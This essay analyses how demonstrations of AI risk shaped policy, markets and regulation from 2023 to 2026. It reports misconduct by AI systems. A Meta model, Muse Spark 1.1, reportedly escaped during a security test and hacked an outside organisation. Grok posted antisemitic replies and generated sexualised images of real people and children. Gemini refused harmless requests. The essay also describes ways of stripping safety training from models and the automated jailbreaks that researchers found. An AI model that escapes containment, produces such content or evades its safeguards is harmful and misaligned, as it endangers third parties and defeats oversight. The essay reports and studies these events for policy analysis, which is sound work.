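None of the senators who made opening statements mentioned the TaskRabbit story. The research behind it reached the Senate through Altman, who proposed that the government license the most capable models and set safety tests for them. As an example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, which is roughly what ARC had tested with GPT-4. Critics saw the proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture, since a licence would be a bigger burden for a newcomer than for OpenAI. Blumenthal, however, thanked Altman for being constructive in pointing out the pitfalls, so the warning had clearly helped OpenAI's standing, at least at that hearing.

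Extinction did not take over the agenda in Congress. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarised members' concerns in May as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. On 13 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, senators held a hearing on civil rights, criminal justice and privacy, which Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) describes as packed. The hearing closest to the signatories' concerns came on 25 July, when the witnesses were Russell, Bengio and Amodei (Hendrix, 2023). Even there, Amodei concentrated on the danger that people would soon be able to misuse models to help make biological weapons, whereas the open letters had been mainly about losing control of AI.

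The British government moved faster and gave more attention to extreme risks. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, it announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety. In the House of Lords on 24 July, Lord Ravensdale compared extreme risks from AI with the worst cases of climate change, which are worth spending on even if unlikely (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Baroness Stowell replied that "scaremongering about the future" must not distract from present opportunities and risks.

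The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Of its four round tables on risks, three dealt with dangers such as misuse by terrorists and loss of control, and one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. This is the best example from 2023 of extreme risks crowding out other subjects. The organisers had explained in advance that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation, which is reasonable for a two-day summit. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. In December Lord Allan still complained, in Parallel Parliament's *AI-generated Public Services Debate* (2023), that the image of a killer robot dominated a debate that should also have covered hospital beds and staff rosters.

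### What Executive Order 14110 covered

President Biden signed the order on 30 October. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and of his dog, had heard what voice cloning could do, and had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. If that account is right, demonstrations other than Bing's and ARC's influenced the president.

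Biden's executive order on AI addressed present harms, so extinction talk had not crowded them out. Biden directed agencies to look at discrimination in hiring, housing, public benefits and criminal justice. He ordered studies of how AI would affect workers, and principles for employers. To counter fraud, he ordered work on labelling AI-generated content and encouraged regulators to use their existing powers. He also tightened the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and asked for a study of open-weight models. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, but only 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological data.

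*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of how a powerful model could pose a serious risk: by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, by enabling cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. The third resembles a more dangerous version of the TaskRabbit exchange and comes closest to the fear behind the open letters. The order gives agencies separate instructions on biology but mostly covers loss of control through its general requirements for testing and reporting. If the order shifted attention at all, it was from loss of control towards misuse, as Amodei had done in July.

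*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 150 instructions to federal bodies in the order. Of these, 21 concerned hiring AI experts into government, and another 23 concerned safety standards, infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons. This last group, the closest to the subjects of the warnings, made up about 15 per cent of the total.

Counting requirements gives a memo the same weight as a major regulation, so deadlines may be a better measure of priorities. Ninety per cent of the requirements in the safety section had a deadline, compared with 64 per cent for civil rights and 50 per cent each for workers and privacy. Stanford's researchers had found that agencies carried out tasks from earlier orders at a considerably higher rate when those tasks had deadlines, or at least that outsiders could confirm a larger share of them. This gives the critics some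 evidence, but it is not conclusive, because much of the civil rights work, such as enforcing the law, has no natural end date.

### The distraction argument

Critics were making their case well before the order. In June, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said a "ghost story" was diverting attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. A *Nature* editorial that month told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that treating hypothetical dangers as more important shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Few critics explained how this shift happens, but four researchers did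 in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

That is plausible, but even if attention is finite, interest in one danger from AI may come at the expense of something unrelated to AI, or may draw people towards AI's other dangers. The early evidence leaned towards the second effect. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, its largest grant to the group until then, and on 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. Buolamwini herself praised Biden's order as quite comprehensive.

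Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how great their impact would be.

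The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

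One result fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading but doesn't establish that there is no effect.

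The experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about policy. Participants read a handful of headlines once and could give every danger a high score, whereas a Senate committee has to choose which hearing to hold and a foundation has to choose which grant to make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result weighs against a simple version of the distraction argument for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics' strongest argument concerned lawmakers' time, which a survey of the public can't measure. Evidence on that has to come from what governments did, and for 2023 the evidence of distraction is limited to the Bletchley agenda and the order's deadlines.

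Extinction warnings may also have less effect on the public than both sides assumed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Blumenthal's remark that his biggest nightmare was AI's effect on jobs fits that finding.

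### The end of the order

Ninety days after Biden signed the order, Stanford HAI could verify that agencies had completed or made substantial progress on 19 of the order's requirements. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The administration also rescinded the companion memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The order's provisions on discrimination ended along with those on powerful models, so both sides of the argument about distraction lost what they had won. The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up at the time of the Bletchley summit, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is the government body that tests AI models.

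## Removing Llama 2's safety training and the dispute over open models

Microsoft could cut Bing's conversations to five exchanges because the chatbot ran on Microsoft's own computers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost that kind of control over its language models in 2023. In February it offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days somebody had put the model on a file-sharing network. On 18 July Meta chose to release the successor, Llama 2, as an open-weight model that almost anyone could use commercially.

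Between the two releases, on 6 June, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Their letter, reproduced in full in Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), is about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, and never mentions biological weapons. Their main example was that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT would refuse. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and that closed ones could entrench a few large companies, but they thought closed models were easier to update and control, at least for the time being. They also compared Meta's thin documentation unfavourably with OpenAI's and asked whether Meta could publish something like OpenAI's account of GPT-4's dangers.

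So openness was already an issue in the Senate, and OpenAI already looked better than Meta, before anyone had demonstrated anything with Llama 2.

### Two demonstrations of weak safeguards

Meta gave Llama 2 extensive safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that people with a copy of the model could remove that training for less than $200. They advised developers to assess this risk before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They acknowledged that open weights allow some useful research and that the models of the time posed limited danger, but they were concerned about later, stronger ones. They did not release the altered model, the data or the exact methods, to avoid helping anyone repeat the work.

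A few months earlier, in July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had shown that a program could produce jailbreaks in bulk that worked on Llama 2 and on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the researchers told the companies before publishing, and the companies took some preliminary measures. The newsletter called for more research on defences and advised governments and companies to reconsider how far they trusted AI systems, and perhaps to keep them out of some critical uses.

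That advice applies to every developer. But the same newsletter described the jailbreaks as another risk made possible by Meta's open model, because the researchers had used open models to develop them. A reader could conclude either that no company's safeguards were reliable or that Meta was endangering everyone else. If attention later shifted from safeguards to openness, the shift began partly with an organisation behind the demonstration.

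### What happened at the Senate forum

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums". Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions. An attendee told Fortune (2023) that each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice.

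One guest was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology. Harris said that Llama 2 had given his engineers instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that the information was already online.

The accounts differ on most other details. The Washington Post reported that Harris's team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping out the model's safeguards. Two senators and another person familiar with the meeting, who spoke to reporters that month, said the weapon was anthrax. They said the engineers had got the answer after some prompting, which leaves it unclear whether the engineers had altered the model. The senators remembered Zuckerberg saying that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube, and Harris answering that no such guides came up there and that Llama 2 gave more detail anyway. One of them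 called the exchange among the only moments of the day that caught people's attention, but nobody pursued it, and the meeting moved on to the next speaker.

Politico's account, published in March 2024, is much less favourable to Harris. According to Benzinga's summary, *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the room burst out laughing. An unnamed official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga produced its summary partly with its own AI tool, so some details may be inaccurate. Recollections from the same month are probably more reliable than a story told six months later, but in such a full room, people could easily have reacted both ways.

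Nobody published the model's answer, so outside experts could not check whether the instructions would have worked. Amodei's remarks to senators in July give some reason to doubt it. He said that parts of the process required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools at the time filled these gaps incompletely and unreliably, though he expected that to change within two or three years. Anthropic's models were stronger than Llama 2, so if they could not fill the gaps reliably, Llama 2 very likely couldn't either.

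### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's reply was a claim about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Llama 2 adds no marginal risk if a would-be attacker is as likely to succeed with a search engine alone as with a search engine and the model, however horrible the model's answer is to read. Harris's demonstration showed only what someone could get with the model. To show that Llama 2 had made the world more dangerous, he would have needed to compare those results with what a second group of engineers could find using only a web browser.

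Zuckerberg didn't make the comparison properly either. Finding a page about anthrax is not the same as having complete and correct instructions, and a beginner may be unable to tell a good page from a bad one. A model could help by gathering scattered information and answering follow-up questions, but it could also waste the attacker's time with wrong answers that sound certain. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment.

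The early experiments gave Zuckerberg some support. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, and found no statistically significant difference between those using a language model and the internet and those using the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar test that month with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

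In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, and found that several well-known studies of the models' dangers had not assessed it. I think they were right about the studies, but a weakness of the standard is that someone has to choose the baseline for comparison.

If each of ten open models raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, no single release looks important, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent.

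### Meta's spending and release plans

Removing safety training reveals no new skill, so under the capability-signal argument, it should not raise investment. Meta's budget is consistent with this. Its capital spending rose from about $28 billion in 2023 to about $39 billion in 2024, but Meta had told investors to expect an increase, largely because of AI, on 26 July 2023, seven weeks before the forum. Investors were displeased when Meta raised its spending forecast in April 2024, and its shares fell by about 10 per cent in a day.

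The alarm also did not deter investors from open models. Two weeks after the forum, the French start-up Mistral released an open-weight model with no built-in moderation, and in December the company raised €385 million.

Zuckerberg said in his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), that Meta's leaders were not "zealots" about openness and would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. For the next two years Meta kept publishing weights, including those of a far larger Llama model in July 2024. But in February 2025 it adopted a policy of holding back any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. The policy fulfilled a promise Meta had made with other companies at a summit in Seoul, so it is hard to credit Harris with it.

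Meta's staffing shows little sign that the company has become more cautious. David Evan Harris (2024), a former employee, told a Senate subcommittee that the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams he had worked on no longer existed.

In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Its shares jumped 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though that figure isn't adjusted for the wider market's movement that day. By August Meta had changed course again, releasing a family of small open models and promising to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. Zuckerberg had cited safety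 in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, but nothing connects either decision to the demonstrations of 2023.

### Whether closed companies looked safer

On 26 July 2023 Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Meta had just signed the same voluntary commitments at the White House as these four companies, but did not join the forum until the following May. The jailbreak study came out the day after the forum was founded and showed that models from three of the four founders had the same kind of weakness as Meta's.

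Companies with closed models have an advantage because they can repair a model or cut off a user, but their safety training is not necessarily harder to weaken. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which customers weakened the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service.

Officials seem to have been slow to learn this. A newsletter from early 2026, *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, describes a private demonstration, more than two years after the jailbreak study, in which the safeguards of popular models failed. The officials watching were shocked because the companies' lobbyists had assured them that guardrails prevented such behaviour.

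It is harder to show that closed companies turned this reputation into favourable rules. A second report in Fortune (2023) observed that the guests' recommendations at the 2023 forum largely matched their companies' interests. This applied equally to Zuckerberg's defence of open models. The best test came in California, where the largest closed companies did not behave as regulatory capture theory predicts.

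### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or materially enable a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

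Much of the dispute was over the bill's clauses on fine-tuning. In the final version, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies of its model unless somebody spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one, in which case that person became the responsible developer. Removing Llama 2's safety training had cost less than $200, so under such a rule the company that published the weights would have been responsible for the altered model. Opponents, including Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, said that no developer could foresee what strangers would do with a model, and that companies would stop publishing weights. Supporters thought that a developer who knows its safeguards will be removed should plan for it.

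Wiener compromised by limiting the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down to copies under their control. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which was roughly the point Zuckerberg had made to Harris. It would not have applied to Llama 2, which was trained with less than a hundredth of the computing power the bill set as its threshold.

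OpenAI and Google, two of the biggest companies with closed models, opposed the bill along with Meta, even though it would have been a fairly good way to hobble Meta, their open rival. Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

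### Federal policy turns in favour of open weights

Miller's list of topics at the first Senate forum includes neither open models nor biological weapons, but both came up at later forums. In November 2023, Arnold (2023) proposed in *AI Insight Forum* holding developers strictly liable for harm from weights they had published, and cited the LLaMA leak.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, delivered a study of open-weight models that Executive Order 14110 had requested. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of any model then available. Under this approach, officials would collect evidence, set thresholds that might signal a need to change policy, and limit access only if the evidence justified it. For biological risks, the agency suggested that the government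 might restrict dangerous materials instead of models.

A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan dropped most of this hesitation. It called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because they might become the global standard, and let developers decide whether to publish weights. It addressed biological risks separately, by requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

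Openness was a reasonable topic after the Llama 2 demonstration, since publishing the weights lets outsiders remove the safety training. It became largely irrelevant once the jailbreak study showed that closed models failed too. Open weights nevertheless got their own federal study, while unreliable safeguards were mostly left to general provisions on testing. The dispute drew attention away from those safeguards, but no American restriction on open weights followed. Competition with China, which the researchers had never raised, influenced that outcome more than concerns about biological risk did.

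### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would remove the safety training, so they removed it themselves first. They fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open models. The altered model remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it may have been slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the original model.

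This is close to what Lermen and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, and it is the clearest case of a company doing what the 2023 demonstrators asked for, whether or not they were the reason. It has the same limits as other assessments of marginal risk. OpenAI chose the comparisons and judged the results, and a model looks safer when compared with open models that other companies have already released.

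### Open models in late 2026

That baseline had risen a long way by the summer of 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a British government estimate that the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that is right, a closed company's safeguards delay the misuse of a given level of hacking ability by about half a year.

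Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) shows that the companies' positions had barely changed since 2023. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that spreading powerful AI was safer than leaving it to a few gatekeepers. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, but did not support a blanket ban on open weights. OpenAI, which sold closed models, signed Nvidia's letter supporting open ones.

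*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that officials discussed with companies in August 2026. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing before release, and American open-weight models would be exempt. This would have surprised the senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in 2023, because nobody can recall open-weight models after release, while developers can switch off closed ones.

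On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a security test and hacked an outside organisation. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg a letter questioning Meta's containment of the model and its decision to reduce the safeguards during testing. Unlike the 2023 letter, which was about possible criminal misuse of Meta's model, this one was about something the model had done by itself. Three days after the letter, Meta announced that it planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

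A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

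## Offensive outputs from Gemini and Grok, and the rules on bias and fake images

Lermen and colleagues had to remove Llama 2's safety training to make the model produce harmful outputs. Google's chatbot, Gemini, began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, and that month it produced historically inaccurate ones because of adjustments Google had made to avoid giving offence. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reported that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got soldiers of several races, and that some requests for the American Founding Fathers produced people who weren't white.

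Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But Google had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but took until late August.

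Gemini's images of multiracial Nazi soldiers were an unplanned failure. They were evidence of poor testing and gave no reason to think Gemini was powerful. Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, used the failure to promote Grok, telling his followers that it showed why Grok was important.

### Alphabet's abnormal return

Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed at $138.75 on Monday 26 February, down 4.5 per cent. That wiped out about $70 billion in a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response*. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.4 per cent. If Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the market, then:

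abnormal return = −4.5 − (−0.4) = −4.1 per cent

Assuming a different β would hardly change the answer, because the market barely moved. Alphabet's return often differs from the market's by a percentage point or two on an ordinary day, so a four-point gap is probably more than noise.

Over a longer window the gap is slightly wider. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a fall of 5.4 per cent in the days after the pause, while the S&P 500 lost 0.3 per cent, an abnormal return of −5.1 per cent. Most of the fall came on the Monday, which makes it harder to attribute to the pictures, because they had been circulating for most of a week and Google had already withdrawn the feature and apologised. Over the weekend critics had moved on to the chatbot's written answers, which may have made the problem look larger than one faulty feature. Investors could have learned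 the news on any of several days.

The fall in Alphabet's share price did not reduce its investment in AI capabilities. In January 2024, before the feature launched, the company had told investors to expect notably higher capital spending that year, and its spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $52 billion in 2024. Its market value rose from $1.7 trillion at the end of February to more than $2 trillion by the end of April.

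### An order about pictures that mainly covers text

On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after Google withdrew the feature, President Trump signed an executive order that mentioned the pictures. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), says "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity ahead of accuracy. It doesn't name Google. Its next example, a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, matches a complaint that Google had apologised for, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

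Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

New contracts must include both principles. If a vendor breaks them, fails to fix the problem and loses the contract, it must also pay for removing the model.

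The order defines a language model as one that gives natural-language responses to users' prompts. It doesn't directly cover image generators, even though two of its three examples concern pictures. The White House's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), extend the paperwork to image tools only "where practicable". This is an odd kind of policy displacement, in which the topic stays the same but the rule mostly doesn't cover the product that prompted the complaint.

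The order also does not cover commercial sales, so Google could have kept offering the same picture generator to the public. It allows exceptions for national security systems. Vendors comply largely by submitting documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model. They must also give users a way to report biased answers. Vought's instructions lapse after two years unless the White House renews them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors in effect assess themselves and that complaints go to the company instead of the government. Agencies must amend existing contracts only where practicable, and most of the big developers already had contracts.

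Gemini's pictures provided memorable examples to support the order but probably did not cause it, because the policy already existed. Trump had begun dismantling federal diversity programmes as soon as he returned to office, and his January order to review Biden's AI policies had called for AI free of ideological bias.

### Grok praises Hitler and xAI gets a defence contract

The order's examples leave out a much more recent scandal involving Grok, which answers users' posts on X, a network xAI bought in March 2025. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk promoted an update to Grok, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial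 and repeated false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compares these episodes with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

On 14 July, six days after Grok's posts, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). According to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025), xAI launched a division for government customers the same day and said it had joined a list from which federal agencies can buy.

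The posts can hardly have won xAI the contract. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that xAI's award "came out of nowhere", when other companies had been under consideration for months. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Senator Warren's office, cites reports that officials had not considered xAI before March. This suggests they began considering it between March and July, probably before the posts. The scandal did not visibly hurt xAI, which got the same contract ceiling as its three rivals. Even if spent in full, that amount would pay for little of an AI company's computing, so the contract is better evidence about xAI's standing than about capability investment.

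The government also took no action against xAI under its new rule on bias. The rule's demand for historical accuracy would seem to apply to a chatbot that casts doubt on the Holocaust, and a coalition of civil society groups told the White House that buying Grok violated the order. Hickok, whose organisation belonged to the coalition, wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not acted. By then Grok was on a military platform that more than 3 million people could use, and xAI was selling it to the rest of the government for 42 cents per agency.

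### Sexualised images and a $20 billion funding round

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would undress real people in photographs on request. Warren (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cites researchers' estimates that Grok produced more than 3 million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Within another week, it said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

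On 6 January, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its $15 billion target. *xAI Raises $20 Billion Series E* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia among the investors. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts xAI's valuation at $230 billion.

Investors had apparently been considering this valuation for weeks. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that xAI was in advanced talks to raise $15 billion at a valuation of $230 billion. By that comparison, the images did not change what investors would pay. They may have come too late to matter, because some investors had probably committed their money before the scandal broke. Heavy investment across the whole sector can explain the extra $5 billion. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $20B in New Funding* (2026) notes that OpenAI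 had secured $22.5 billion from SoftBank a week earlier.

On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk ran both companies, so the apparent rise in xAI's value after the scandal is weak evidence of how outside investors saw the episode.

Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, the backfire was intended, and it worked through publicity without requiring anyone to believe that Grok was especially capable. The suspicion is unproven, and the valuation reported in November makes it hard to argue that the controversy affected the January round. Sacra reports that X's subscription business reached $1 billion a year in February. Some people may have subscribed to get the image tool, but the figure doesn't count them separately.

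### Why Alphabet's shares fell and xAI kept its price

Neither Gemini's nor Grok's failure showed a new capability. Other companies' models could also alter photographs convincingly, but Grok was readier to undress the people in them. Alphabet's share price fell and xAI's valuation held steady, which is consistent with the capability-signal argument but is a weak test of it.

The difference between the two companies probably has more to do with who owned them and what they sold. Alphabet's shareholders could sell within seconds, while xAI's investors had bought in through private deals and could not easily sell. Google also makes most of its money from a search engine that people expect to be accurate, so a chatbot that gets the Founding Fathers wrong threatens an established business. xAI had much less to lose. Sacra estimates its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full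 year, at about $500 million at the end of 2025, excluding X's advertising. Investors valued the company at $230 billion, or 460 times that. They were betting on enormous computing clusters and on models that xAI had yet to build, so a month of disgusting outputs from the current model did little to change their view.

A frightening display of power would be directly relevant to that bet. Embarrassing outputs mainly affect customers, advertisers and regulators, and investors can ignore such outputs as long as they expect those groups to tolerate them.

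### Laws on sexual deepfakes

Governments responded much faster to Grok's images than to its praise of Hitler, partly because several had laws against sexual deepfakes ready or in preparation.

| | In place or under way before the images | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal law of May 2025 against publishing sexual deepfakes; a bill letting victims sue, which the Senate first passed in 2024 | State attorneys general open investigations; the Senate passes the victims' bill again on 13 January |
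| United Kingdom | An offence of creating such images, enacted in June 2025 but not yet in force; a planned ban on "nudification" tools, announced in December 2025 | The regulator Ofcom investigates X from 12 January; ministers promise to bring the offence into force |
| European Union | A 2024 directive telling member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by 2027; a bill amending the AI Act, with no ban on nudification | The European Commission investigates X from 26 January; lawmakers add a ban to the bill |
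| Asia | General powers to block websites and order removals | India orders X to act on 2 January; Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok for a few weeks |

In Britain and the United States, the images sped up existing measures. The clearest addition was the European ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who was steering the bill. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is nearly the opposite of policy displacement, since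 the rule addresses the harm that people had seen.

Ofcom's investigation of X shows how an agency's remit can limit which part of a problem it examines. British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't produce pornography. Ofcom is therefore examining whether X assessed and controlled the risk of illegal posts, although a chatbot made the images. It could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

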